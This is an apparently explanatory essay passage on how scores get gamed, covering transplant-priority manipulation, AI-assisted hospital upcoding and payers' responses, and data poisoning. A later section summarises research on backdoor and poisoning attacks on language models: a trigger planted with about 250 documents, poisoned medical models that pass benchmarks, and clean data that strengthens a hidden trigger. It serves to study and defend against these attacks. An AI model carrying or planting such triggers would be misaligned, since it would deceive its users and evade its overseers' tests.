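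The ranking is too uncertain to serve as evidence against a particular insurer. Half of the contracts had 49 or fewer people in the data, and resampling the data could easily move a typical contract by dozens of places. People who expect to fall ill may also prefer certain plans, which would make those plans appear to exaggerate. Even the difference in treatment is ambiguous, because an insurer whose members go untreated may have recorded illnesses they don't have or failed to treat illnesses they do have.

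## Clinicians and hospitals that respond to scores

An insurer that adds diagnoses to its members' records wants revenue, but a doctor may have a better reason to raise a patient's score. Transplant doctors have a duty to each patient, and a higher place on the waiting list can save a life. But donor organs are scarce, so a patient who moves up the list pushes others down.

### The liver score and the German scandal

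The United States began to rank adults waiting for a liver by MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, in 2002, and Germany followed in 2006. The original formula is

MELD = 6.43 + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine).

Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails to clear it, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Any of these values below 1 counts as 1, and MELD scores run from 6 to 40. Wiesner and colleagues (2003), in *Model for end-stage liver disease (MELD) and allocation of donor livers*, tested the score on 3,437 Americans on the waiting list. Its AUC for predicting death within three months was 0.83. About 6 per cent of patients with scores from 10 to 19 died in that time, compared with 53 per cent of those with scores from 30 to 39.

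Laboratory tests are harder to influence than some of the criteria they replaced. Before 2002, American liver-transplant candidates got extra priority if they were in intensive care. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) found that intensive-care use fell after the switch to laboratory tests, most sharply where several transplant centres competed. Some centres had probably been putting patients in intensive care to raise their priority.

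MELD still depends on what hospitals report. Dialysis lowers creatinine without curing the kidneys, so the formula sets creatinine to 4, its maximum, for any patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a score of 15. A false report of dialysis would add 9.57 × ln(4), or about 13 points, raising the score to 28.

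In 2012 the public learned that doctors at some German hospitals had sent false patient data to Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries. Auditors later found serious breaches at four liver programmes, including those in Göttingen and Leipzig. One method was to report dialysis that patients had not received. A Göttingen court acquitted a surgeon of attempted manslaughter in 2015, and a federal court upheld the acquittal two years later. Germany had by then made it a crime to falsify such data. The number of organ donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. If the scandal contributed to this, the decline is an example of Campbell's second claim, that pressure on an indicator also harms the activity it measures.

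The falsified scores would have been hard to detect from patients' outcomes. A patient whose score rises to 28 is likely to get a liver soon, so nobody finds out whether that patient would have died waiting. Auditors had to compare the reports with the hospitals' own records.

### Heart patients and the devices that give priority

In October 2018 the United States replaced its three priority tiers for heart transplants with six. A committee wrote the rules for these tiers. The rules aren't a model fitted to data and don't predict a patient's risk of death, but they use recorded facts about patients, including their treatment, as a proxy for urgency. A patient with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart move blood, can qualify for the second tier. A patient on high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat usually qualifies only for the third. Under the old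 rules, both could be in the top tier.

Early analyses of national data found that the share of heart recipients on temporary mechanical support before their transplant rose from roughly one in ten to four in ten. Part of that rise would have happened even if no doctor had changed a treatment. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, ten of them are on support, and 20 hearts become available. About two of the 20 recipients will be patients on support if support gives no priority, but ten will be if those patients go first.

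A better test is to look at patients when they join the list. Parker and colleagues (2020) did this in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* and found that balloon pumps had become more common among new candidates and high-dose drugs less common. A sudden change in how ill the patients were would not easily explain a switch between two treatments just after their priority changed.

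Using a pump to raise a patient's priority differs from falsely reporting dialysis because the record is true. The patient has the pump, faces its risks of bleeding, infection and poor circulation in the leg, and may benefit from it. An auditor who compared the report with the chart would find nothing wrong. But having a pump used to mean that drugs could not stabilise the patient, and now it can also mean that the doctor wanted to move the patient up the list. Patients who would do well on drugs alone may wait longer if their doctors don't give them a pump.

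### Notes that turn into bills

American hospitals have a similar incentive when they bill for a stay. They usually receive a fixed amount set by the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of admissions with similar expected costs. Many of these categories have several levels, and a secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move the patient to a higher-paying level.

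Only some diagnoses raise the payment. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, an article by the documentation specialist Cheryl Ericson, about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes count as a complication or comorbidity. One criterion for the list was that the condition would lengthen the hospital stay by at least a day in at least 75 per cent of patients. The higher payment is thus based on a past relationship between a diagnosis and the care that patients needed.

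Two kinds of AI tool now affect which diagnoses appear on the bill. Ambient scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note. Coding tools search the notes, laboratory results and earlier records for conditions the hospital could bill for. *Policy brief*, a paper on ambient scribes and the "coding arms race", reports that vendors first promoted scribes as a way to save doctors time but increasingly market them as a way to increase revenue.

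Hospitals were coding more intensively well before these tools spread. The health department's inspector general found that hospitals steadily shifted towards billing Medicare for more severe conditions from 2014 to 2019, when people still did most of the coding. The new question is how much AI has added to that shift.

### What the Blue Cross studies found

The insurers' case rests largely on two analyses from 2026. The first, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, is by Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues at Blue Health Intelligence. This company is the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies insure over 100 million Americans. The analysis appears to be in-house research, so insurers, who pay the hospitals' bills, probably funded it.

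The researchers used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and counted an admission as complex if its secondary diagnoses put it at a higher payment level. They compared the 10 per cent of hospitals where the complex share had grown most with all the others. The share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent in those hospitals and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent in the others.

This comparison groups hospitals by how much their coding grew, not by the tools they used, so it does not test the effect of AI. Some tenth of hospitals will always grow fastest, partly by luck. The smallest hospitals in the study had about 42 relevant admissions a quarter, so chance alone could easily move their complex share by 8 percentage points. The fastest-growing group's fairly steady rise over three years suggests that luck does not explain all of its growth. The hospitals in this group also began below the others,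 as one would expect if they had been recording too little, but they ended above them.

For childbirth, Wennberg and colleagues looked at a code for anaemia caused by blood loss, which can follow heavy bleeding after delivery. This time they separated hospitals where the code's share of maternity admissions had grown by more than 30 per cent from the rest.

| Hospitals | Anaemia code, 2022 | Anaemia code, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
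|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth | 4.0 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Low growth | 7.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The high-growth hospitals gave 20 transfusions for every 100 anaemia codes in 2022 and 10 in 2025. For every 100 codes they added, they gave about five more transfusions. The extra diagnoses were therefore much milder on average, or some of them were wrong.

The same figures support part of the hospitals' defence. In 2022 the high-growth group recorded anaemia half as often as the other hospitals, although its transfusion rate was only a little lower, so it had probably been missing cases. About half of the later increase brought it level with the others, and the rest took it well above them.

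One Blue Cross insurer audited charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code had risen unusually fast, from 2.9 per cent in 2022 to 23.5 per cent in 2024. Fewer than 20 per cent of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5 in 100 mothers both had the code and met the criteria. The audit is the strongest evidence of overcoding in the report because it uses patients' charts, but it covers a single outlier, and the insurer conducted it with its own obstetrician.

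Inpatient costs per member rose 9 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that rise to coding. Their method compares actual spending with what it would have been had the share of complex admissions stayed at its earlier level. If patients really became sicker, the method counts the added cost of their illness as coding.

The evidence for a link to AI is mainly timing. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* also examined hospitals known to use AI. At one of them, a measure of complexity rose 6.7 per cent after the hospital announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 per cent at other facilities in the same state. This is the right kind of comparison, but one hospital is weak evidence. The association says that $663 million of inpatient spending "may be tied to" AI coding tools and at least $1.67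 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding.

The association published its second analysis in September. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that more complex coding added $942 million to the Blue Cross companies' inpatient costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 per cent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 per cent. Diagnoses of anaemia also rose, but transfusions did not.

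The association's staff have been more cautious than some of the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, said several factors affect coding and AI tools seem to be "playing a role" (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, a doctor at the association, granted there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026). Hashmi asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge from the other. An AI tool could explain the difference, but so could a new billing manager or a programme to improve notes.

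### Studies of AI scribes

For *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, Trilliant Health chose six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes and followed their billing for outpatient visits from 2018 to 2024. Trilliant is a research company that advises drug makers as well as the hospitals that send these bills and the insurers that pay them. This study, too, appears to be in-house work.

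Doctors bill these visits at one of several levels. The share billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients, depending on the system, and by 7 to 12 points for established patients.

The study has no comparison group, and most of the period came before scribes were common. The rules also changed in 2021, letting doctors choose the level by the difficulty of their decisions or the total time they spent, with less weight on the patient's history and examination. In an earlier Trilliant analysis, one high-level code for established patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 per cent of visits to physician offices between 2018 and 2023. Much of the change at the six systems might therefore have happened without AI.

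Trilliant thinks the rise probably reflects better documentation, since doctors may have billed too little in the past because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution. It also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors in unrelated systems. That argument is weak because all six systems face the same payment rules, so each can respond to the same incentive without coordinating with the others, as insurers did in Medicare Advantage.

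*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, a study at the University of California, San Francisco, has a better design because it compares doctors who adopted an AI scribe with colleagues who did not, before and after adoption. The university's summary says the study covered 1,565 doctors and nearly 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 5.8 per cent more relative value units, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, far less than the $13,000 that one vendor advertises.

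The Becker's article *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that adopters also saw 2.8 per cent more patients a week. Together, these figures suggest that about half of the gain came from more visits and half from higher billing per visit. The researchers could not determine whether the extra billing reflected more care or fuller notes and coding. They found no rise in denied claims, but this is limited reassurance, because a more detailed note makes a claim harder to deny whether or not the patient needed more care. The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed from the rest.

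### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals and the vendors of AI coding tools say the old notes were incomplete. In HFMA's news report *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack, director of perspectives and analysis at the association of hospital finance staff, argues that the tools find conditions that were already in the record but that nobody had coded. Vendors also say they are correcting years of poor documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

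Stack also rejects transfusion as a test of whether a patient had anaemia, because doctors often treat anaemia with iron or just monitor it. The official rules support this. According to RACmonitor, a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if the condition required evaluation, tests, treatment, a longer stay or more nursing. Ericson accepts that some hospitals report anaemia too often, and would not ask a surgeon to add the diagnosis when the patient had received only routine blood tests. Two honest coders could therefore disagree about the same chart if they differ on how much monitoring is routine.

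The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that patients are older and sicker, and that simpler cases have moved out of hospital. It cites a rise of about 5 per cent in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But this index is the average payment weight of a hospital's admissions, which depends on the diagnoses the hospital codes, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients had not changed. Ageing also cannot explain why anaemia codes tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

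### Telling fuller recording from upcoding

Claims data show which codes a hospital submitted, but not which ones it should have submitted. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026), which is about private Medicare plans, notes that researchers have no data that label individual diagnoses as upcoded. Most methods for detecting upcoding count diagnoses over a fixed period, without allowing for conditions that the comparison group failed to record. Software released with the paper simulates records with known upcoding and undercoding, so researchers can at least check whether a method would find them.

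For anaemia after childbirth, a laboratory value offers a more direct test. Reviewers could apply one fixed definition, based on blood loss and haemoglobin, to charts from before and after a hospital adopted the tool, without knowing each chart's date or whether the hospital had coded the condition. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 mothers meet the definition in both periods, and the hospital used to code 40 of them. If it now codes all 80 and almost nobody else, the tool has improved the record. If it codes 120 mothers and only 50 of them meet the definition, most of the increase is upcoding.

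Reviewers also have to examine patients without the code. The Blue Cross audit covered only cases with the code, so it could find false diagnoses but not missed ones. An audit that was limited to missed diagnoses would have the opposite bias.

A hospital group could test whether AI caused the change by introducing the tool at one site after another in random order. If coding rose at each site soon after the tool arrived and not before, a national rule change or an ageing population would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could then check for any extra care, including transfusions, iron, repeat blood tests and longer stays.

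Trilliant points out that scribes also leave a digital record of each visit, which auditors could compare with the bill. This would work well for checking the length of a visit, but less well for checking a condition that a coding tool found in an old laboratory result and nobody discussed with the patient.

Some diagnoses would pass all these tests for accuracy and still distort payment. According to Bot Mutiny, the health economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many of the newly captured diagnoses are legitimate, but some make no difference to the patient's care. The price of a code reflects the patients who used to have it, so paying that price for every low blood count would be too much, as it was for the mild heart disease that an insurer found by searching charts.

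### What downcoding does to a code

Insurers have responded with downcoding, paying claims at a lower level than the hospital billed. The American Hospital Association says that some insurers do this automatically, without looking at the medical record, and often reverse the decision when a hospital appeals. It also complains that the same insurers describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it. Blue Cross's Chalker has said that a clinician always reviews clinical denials, but that assurance may not cover downcoding, which reduces a payment without denying it.

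Insurers and hospitals both have a lot of money at stake. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites forecasts that AI would save the insurer UnitedHealth nearly $1 billion in 2026 and the hospital chain HCA about $400 million.

These responses change what a code means. As a simplified example, suppose that 75 of a hospital's 1,000 maternity patients have anaemia that requires $2,000 of extra care.

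1. At first, doctors record the diagnosis for 50 of these patients and for nobody else. The insurer pays $2,000 for each code. A code tells it that the patient needed the extra care, although the hospital receives nothing for the 25 patients it missed.
2. The hospital buys a coding tool, which finds those 25 patients and another 75 with a low blood count who need no extra care. The insurer now pays $300,000 for care that costs $150,000. A code means only a 50 per cent chance that the patient needed the care. The absence of a code has become more informative, because no one who needed care is without one.
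3. The insurer cannot tell the two groups apart from the claims, so its software pays only $1,000 for each code. The total is again $150,000, which matches the cost of care. But a second hospital that still records just 50 serious cases now receives $50,000 instead of $100,000.
4. The second hospital has to code more patients to recover the money, so it buys the tool too. Like Medicare's flat cut, the insurer's response has penalised the hospital whose codes were still reliable.

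The hospital also learns less from the insurer's decisions than before, because a program that halves every payment doesn't identify unnecessary diagnoses, as a reviewer who read the charts and rejected 75 codes would have. It would lose $1,000 for each doubtful code it dropped.

Appeals can become less informative in the same way. If an appeal costs $200 and would restore $1,000, it is worth making only when the chance of success is above 20 per cent, so an appeal is some evidence of a good case. If AI can write the appeal for $20, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. The hospital may then appeal almost every decision, and the insurer has to either read the charts after all or automate its answers to the appeals too.

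*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) models this conflict by applying a mathematical framework for AI agents in financial markets to medical billing. It tracks the gap between the prevailing level of billing and what accurate coding would produce. If many hospitals' tools raise bills together and many insurers' tools deny claims together, billing and denials both grow, and testing either side's tool alone would not reveal the problem. This part of the paper argues by analogy and does not measure real claims.

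An insurer could instead look for a feature that is harder to inflate. Ericson says that some insurers already refuse to pay for anaemia unless the hospital treated it, and often count only a transfusion as treatment. This would block most of the codes that hospitals can add with little effort, but it would also deny payment for patients whom doctors had properly treated with iron. It would also give hospitals a financial reason to transfuse patients in borderline cases, much as the heart rules reward doctors for choosing a pump. The Blue Cross data show little sign of this so far, since transfusions at the high-growth hospitals rose by only 0.4 percentage points. If it did happen, coding and treatment would match again, and a study that looked for a mismatch would miss the problem.

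## Data poisoning: when altered records train the next model

A diagnosis code that a hospital adds to raise a bill stays in the records after the insurer has paid. If a developer later trains a predictor on those records, the code influences what the predictor learns. Data poisoning means placing misleading examples in a model's training data. The term usually implies an attacker, but people who alter records for money can do similar damage without intending to.

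Feature gaming happens after training and leaves the model unchanged, as when a borrower closes two credit cards before applying for a loan to get a better score. Data poisoning changes the model itself, because the records are altered before training or between rounds of training. It can therefore also change the scores of people whose own records are accurate.

Intent is a less reliable way to distinguish gaming from data poisoning. A borrower who closes cards wants a better score, whereas an attacker wants to change the model. But if the lender trains its next model on the borrower's record, the closed cards affect that model too. One such record hardly matters, but thousands of borrowers who close cards for the same reason can lead the model to give little weight to having few cards.

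### Records altered for payment

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members. 900 cost $6,000 a year each, and the other 100 have a disease that adds $1,000. The records show exactly these 100 cases, so a formula fitted to them pays $1,000 for the diagnosis. The insurer then records the diagnosis for another 100 members who don't have the disease. Half of the recorded cases are now false, and the government overpays by $100,000 a year.

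The government refits the formula to the new records. The 200 members with the diagnosis cost $6,500 on average and the other 800 cost $6,000, so the weight on the diagnosis falls to $500. If the people with spurious diagnoses cost no more than other members, the rule is

new weight = old weight × share of recorded cases that are genuine.

Total payments are correct again, but the insurer now receives $6,500 for a genuine patient who costs $7,000. It loses money on everyone who has the disease, so it has a reason to avoid them. A calibration check on the new records would show no error, because people with a predicted cost of $6,500 do cost that much on average.

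False records of one disease can also distort the payment for another disease that is recorded correctly. Suppose another 100 members have heart disease, which adds $2,000, and none of them has the first disease. The insurer falsely records the first disease for all of these heart patients and for nobody else. The best-fitting formula now pays $1,000 for the first disease and only $1,000 for heart disease, and it predicts every member's cost exactly. But a second insurer that truthfully records only heart disease would receive $1,000 for each heart patient, who costs $2,000 extra.

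In these examples the costs are accurate but the diagnoses are false. Retraining can go wrong for a different reason when doctors act on a model's predictions, because treatment changes the outcomes even if the features are accurate.

### Whose records should set Medicare's prices

Medicare limits this problem by fitting its payment formula for private insurers to records from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little reason to add diagnoses. A false diagnosis from a private insurer raises that insurer's payment but isn't used to fit the formula. The protection is incomplete because hospitals can also earn more in traditional Medicare by recording more serious conditions.

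The training data are also old. The current formula uses diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). CMS had proposed moving to data from 2023 and 2024.

The alternative is to fit the formula to the insurers' own records of diagnoses, costs and services. CMS (2025) confirmed in a fact sheet that it has been working on this. According to Johnson (2026), in a presentation to MedPAC titled *Considerations for implementing Medicare Advantage encounter data in risk adjustment*, the agency had said it might begin as early as 2027 but did not propose such a model for that year.

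Johnson shows where one weight in the current formula comes from. Diabetes without complications adds $1,727 to a person's expected annual spending. Dividing this by the national average of $10,402 gives 0.166, the amount the diagnosis adds to a risk score. The weight could be higher or lower if it were fitted to insurers' records. It would tend to fall if insurers record milder cases than traditional Medicare does, or treat the disease more cheaply.

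Lower weights might not reduce payments. In Johnson's illustration, an insurer bids $900 a month per member and receives its bid plus 65 per cent of the amount by which its risk-adjusted benchmark exceeds the bid. The benchmark before risk adjustment is the average spending in traditional Medicare in that county, $1,000, divided by the average risk score there. The insurer's members score 1.10 under the current formula, and the flat cut of 5.9 per cent reduces that to 1.035.

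| Formula | Insurer's score | Average score in traditional Medicare | Benchmark before risk adjustment | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, with the cut | 1.035 | 1.000 | $1,000 | $988 |
| One formula from insurers' records, no cut | 1.000 | 0.909 | $1,100 | $1,030 |
| A separate formula for each programme, no cut | 1.000 | 1.000 | $1,000 | $965 |

In the second row, the new formula lowers everyone's score by the same proportion. The insurer's lower score reduces its payment, but the lower score in traditional Medicare raises the benchmark. These two changes cancel out, so the payment rises only because the cut for coding is gone. The law requires that cut only until the formula uses insurers' data, and CMS has indicated that it doesn't intend to apply one afterwards.

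Separate formulas would stop the average difference in coding from raising payments by treating the two populations as equally ill. Johnson expects this assumption to cause little error at first, but perhaps more as the populations diverge. The formulas would still favour insurers that code more than their rivals. Suppose two insurers each have 100 patients who really have a condition and cost $1,000 extra each, and one insurer also records 100 spurious cases. A formula fitted to both insurers' records pays about $667 per diagnosis. The insurer with spurious cases receives about $133,000 for $100,000 of care, while the other receives about $67,000 for the same care.

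Johnson also considers basing the benchmarks on private plans' spending. This would remove the overall effects of coding and favourable selection, but the data are incomplete. For example, insurers don't report the fixed amounts they pay some providers for each patient. MedPAC has not taken a position on any of these options.

### Attacks on language models

An attacker can poison a model even if it never makes predictions about them. Large language models are vulnerable to poisoning because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web, which anyone can add to.

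Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack that inserted false medical information into a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data made harmful answers significantly more likely. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give the increase in harmful answers as a modest 4.8 per cent.

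The percentage of training data that is poisoned may be a poor guide to how hard such attacks are. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, a trigger phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

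The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Training on more text therefore did not protect the larger models, though it would have if the attack had required a fixed share of the data.

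Gibberish is easy to measure but not especially dangerous. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models, after their main training, to comply with harmful requests through a planted backdoor. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The study does not establish that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or subtler behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

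### What the benchmarks missed

Common medical benchmarks did not reveal which of Alber and colleagues' models were poisoned. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also found that poisoned data didn't markedly lower their models' benchmark scores. But it did shift the models' internal weights, which might offer a way to detect the poisoning.

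A benchmark can miss a narrow attack. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, five of them on the poisoned topic. A clean model answers 800 correctly, including four of those five. A poisoned model that gets all five wrong scores 79.6 per cent instead of 80, a drop smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A backdoor can leave the score unchanged, because none of the questions contains the trigger.

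Alber's team also tested a screen that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, which would determine whether clinicians tolerate the screen.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of how health systems should oversee these models, concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main evidence of safety. It adds that for tools that look up documents, instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoning. Such an attack alters what the model reads after training, so its timing resembles that of feature gaming.

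### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A developer might test each batch of data separately by training a model on it and checking how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail. The researchers told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the original model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

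They found the same pattern in a small image classifier. The poisoned examples were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. After training on them, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the data cannot show which one goes with German. Training tends to associate German with the task, and this association has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, so the name becomes the better explanation.

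Clean data doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model stopped answering in German, and they cite earlier work in which clean data weakened a poison. Most of their experiments used two small language models and data they made themselves, so it is unclear how often the effect would occur in commercial training. But the results show that a batch can pass a test on its own and still do harm in a larger data set.

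### People who coordinate their data

The people whom a model scores can also change its training data together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study groups such as freelancers on a job platform. A single freelancer supplies too little data to affect the model, but a group can agree on a change that all its members make. If the group supplies a share α of the data, the platform trains on

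P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the data people would otherwise have supplied and P* is the data as altered by the group.

One possible aim is to plant a signal. Members add an inconspicuous mark to their records and attach the label they want, so that the model learns to associate the two. If the platform finds the best classifier for its data, the share of people with the mark who then get that label is at least

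1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α.

Here ξ is the share of unaltered records that already carry the mark. Among those records, Δ is the largest amount by which the probability of any other label exceeds that of the desired one. If ξ is 0.001 and Δ is 0.5, a group with 0.5 per cent of the data succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. A small group can succeed with a rare mark because few other records pair that mark with a different label.

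Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that predicts which computing skills a person has. Groups that changed both the text and the skill label could control the prediction by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. People often can't change the label, and groups that could change only the text needed about 10 per cent of the résumés with the desired skill. They could reliably get the skill onto the model's list of predictions, but not into first place.

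The number of users needed varies between settings. In one test in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), just under 5 per cent was enough, although the theory guaranteed success only at about 10 per cent.

Recruiting members may be harder than influencing the model, because people who stay out may benefit anyway. Suppose joining costs c, a successful group is worth S to a member, and an outsider gets a fraction γ of that. Joining pays only if S − c > γS, or

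S > c/(1 − γ).

If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.6, nobody gains by joining until S exceeds 0.5, and then everyone does. Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the results depend on the groups' sizes and on how closely their aims match.

Planting a signal is technically the same as planting a backdoor, with the mark as the trigger. Hardt and colleagues nonetheless call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because members legitimately pursue their own interests where these differ from the company's. Since the technique is the same, whether it is legitimate has to depend mainly on whether members state anything false and who is harmed.

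A data strike, in which users withhold their data, is the easiest case to defend because nobody makes a false statement. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists these strikes as one way users can gain leverage over a company. A group that tries to make a model ignore a sensitive demographic trait also has a good case, if the main harm is that the company's predictions become slightly less accurate.

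Freelancers who plant a signal in their records to get credit for skills they lack are harder to defend, because they mislead employers and push qualified people down the list. If the model had been overlooking skills they do have, the same signal would correct an error. A group that altered its medical records could change the treatment that strangers receive, and even a sympathetic aim would hardly justify that.

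### Goodhart effects and sabotage

Poisoning is a Goodhart effect when the people who alter the data gain through the measure itself, for example by a higher payment or a better score. The insurer's spurious diagnoses and the freelancers' marks both qualify. Both are adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, although one may be fraud and the other legitimate. The insurer need not have intended to harm the formula.

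Someone who plants medical misinformation to harm patients is committing sabotage, since they gain nothing from a score. The same is true of a bank that poisons a rival's records to make the rival lend badly. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart arguably covers both cases, but calling them Goodhart effects would hide a difference in how to prevent them. The government can discourage spurious diagnoses by paying less for them, whereas changing the reward for a score would not stop a saboteur. Developers would have to control who can add to the training data and check where the data came from.

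Sabotage can still involve a Goodhart effect on the accuracy metric. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. This attacker benefits if the developer releases any model that scores well on a benchmark. But if the benchmark misses the poison only because it has no questions on the topic, it was incomplete from the start, and relying on it did not make it a worse test.

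## Building and judging predictors that people respond to

People can change their features once a predictor is in use, and clean training data do not protect it from this. Developers can account for these changes when they fit the predictor, or try to make manipulation harder. They also need evidence of how the predictor affects people, because its accuracy after deployment can rise while outcomes get worse.

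### Fitting a formula that anticipates manipulation

Almost fifty years after stating the law, Goodhart applied it to machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, describe a developer who fits a weighted sum of features to records of people who had no reason to alter them. The developer publishes the weights, and the next group of people changes its features in response. With the quadratic costs of the best-response model, a feature with weight w adds w²/c to everyone's score. The total error, which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias, is

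bias = (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …) / c.

Because the bias depends on squared weights, a formula that relies heavily on one feature is easier to game than one that spreads its weight across several. Suppose c is 4 and two features always have the same value before manipulation. A weight of 4 on one feature gives the same predictions on unmanipulated records as a weight of 2 on each, but it produces a bias of 4 points instead of 2.

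Ridge regression, a standard method, shrinks the weights by adding a penalty proportional to this same sum of squared weights. Developers normally use it to stop a formula from fitting noise, but it also reduces the reward for manipulation. LASSO instead penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum equals the bias in an extreme case, where changing a feature by up to one unit takes almost no effort and any larger change is prohibitively difficult. Everyone then changes every feature by about one unit.

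Developers usually choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They set aside part of the training records, fit the formula to the rest with various penalties, and keep the penalty whose formula best predicts the records they set aside. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this fails to detect Goodhart bias, because all the records date from before anyone responded. Suppose the outcome is exactly twice a feature with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and c is 4 for everyone. On clean records, a weight of 2 has no error and a weight of 1.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, so cross-validation favours 2. Once people respond, the average squared error is 1 for the weight of 2 and 0.57 for the weight of 1.5.

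Shrinking the weights is only a rough remedy. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a method that corrects the bias directly:

1. Take a candidate set of weights.
2. Change the features in the training records as those people would have changed them if they had faced these weights.
3. Measure the error on the altered records, and keep the candidate with the lowest error.

In the example, this method keeps the weight of 2 and lowers the formula's constant by 1, which removes the error. The right correction depends on the costs. A company that inflates its accounts may care about the percentage by which it exaggerates, so larger companies add larger amounts. Correcting that requires a lower weight rather than a lower constant. If c is again 4, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.46. Companies then inflate the feature by about 37 per cent, which brings the effective weight on its true value back to 2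 (1.46 × 1.37).

A developer who refits a formula after deployment may therefore learn something about how people gamed it. A lower constant suggests that everyone added a similar amount, and lower weights suggest that people inflated their features in proportion. Gamba and Hennesy predict that in credit scoring, the weight will fall on any feature that helped to predict repayment in the clean data.

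The method requires the developer to know how hard manipulation is. The researchers in Kenya, who used a similar method, had to run an experiment to find this out. The formulas for these corrections also assume that manipulation is equally hard for everyone.

### Whether to drop a feature that people can game

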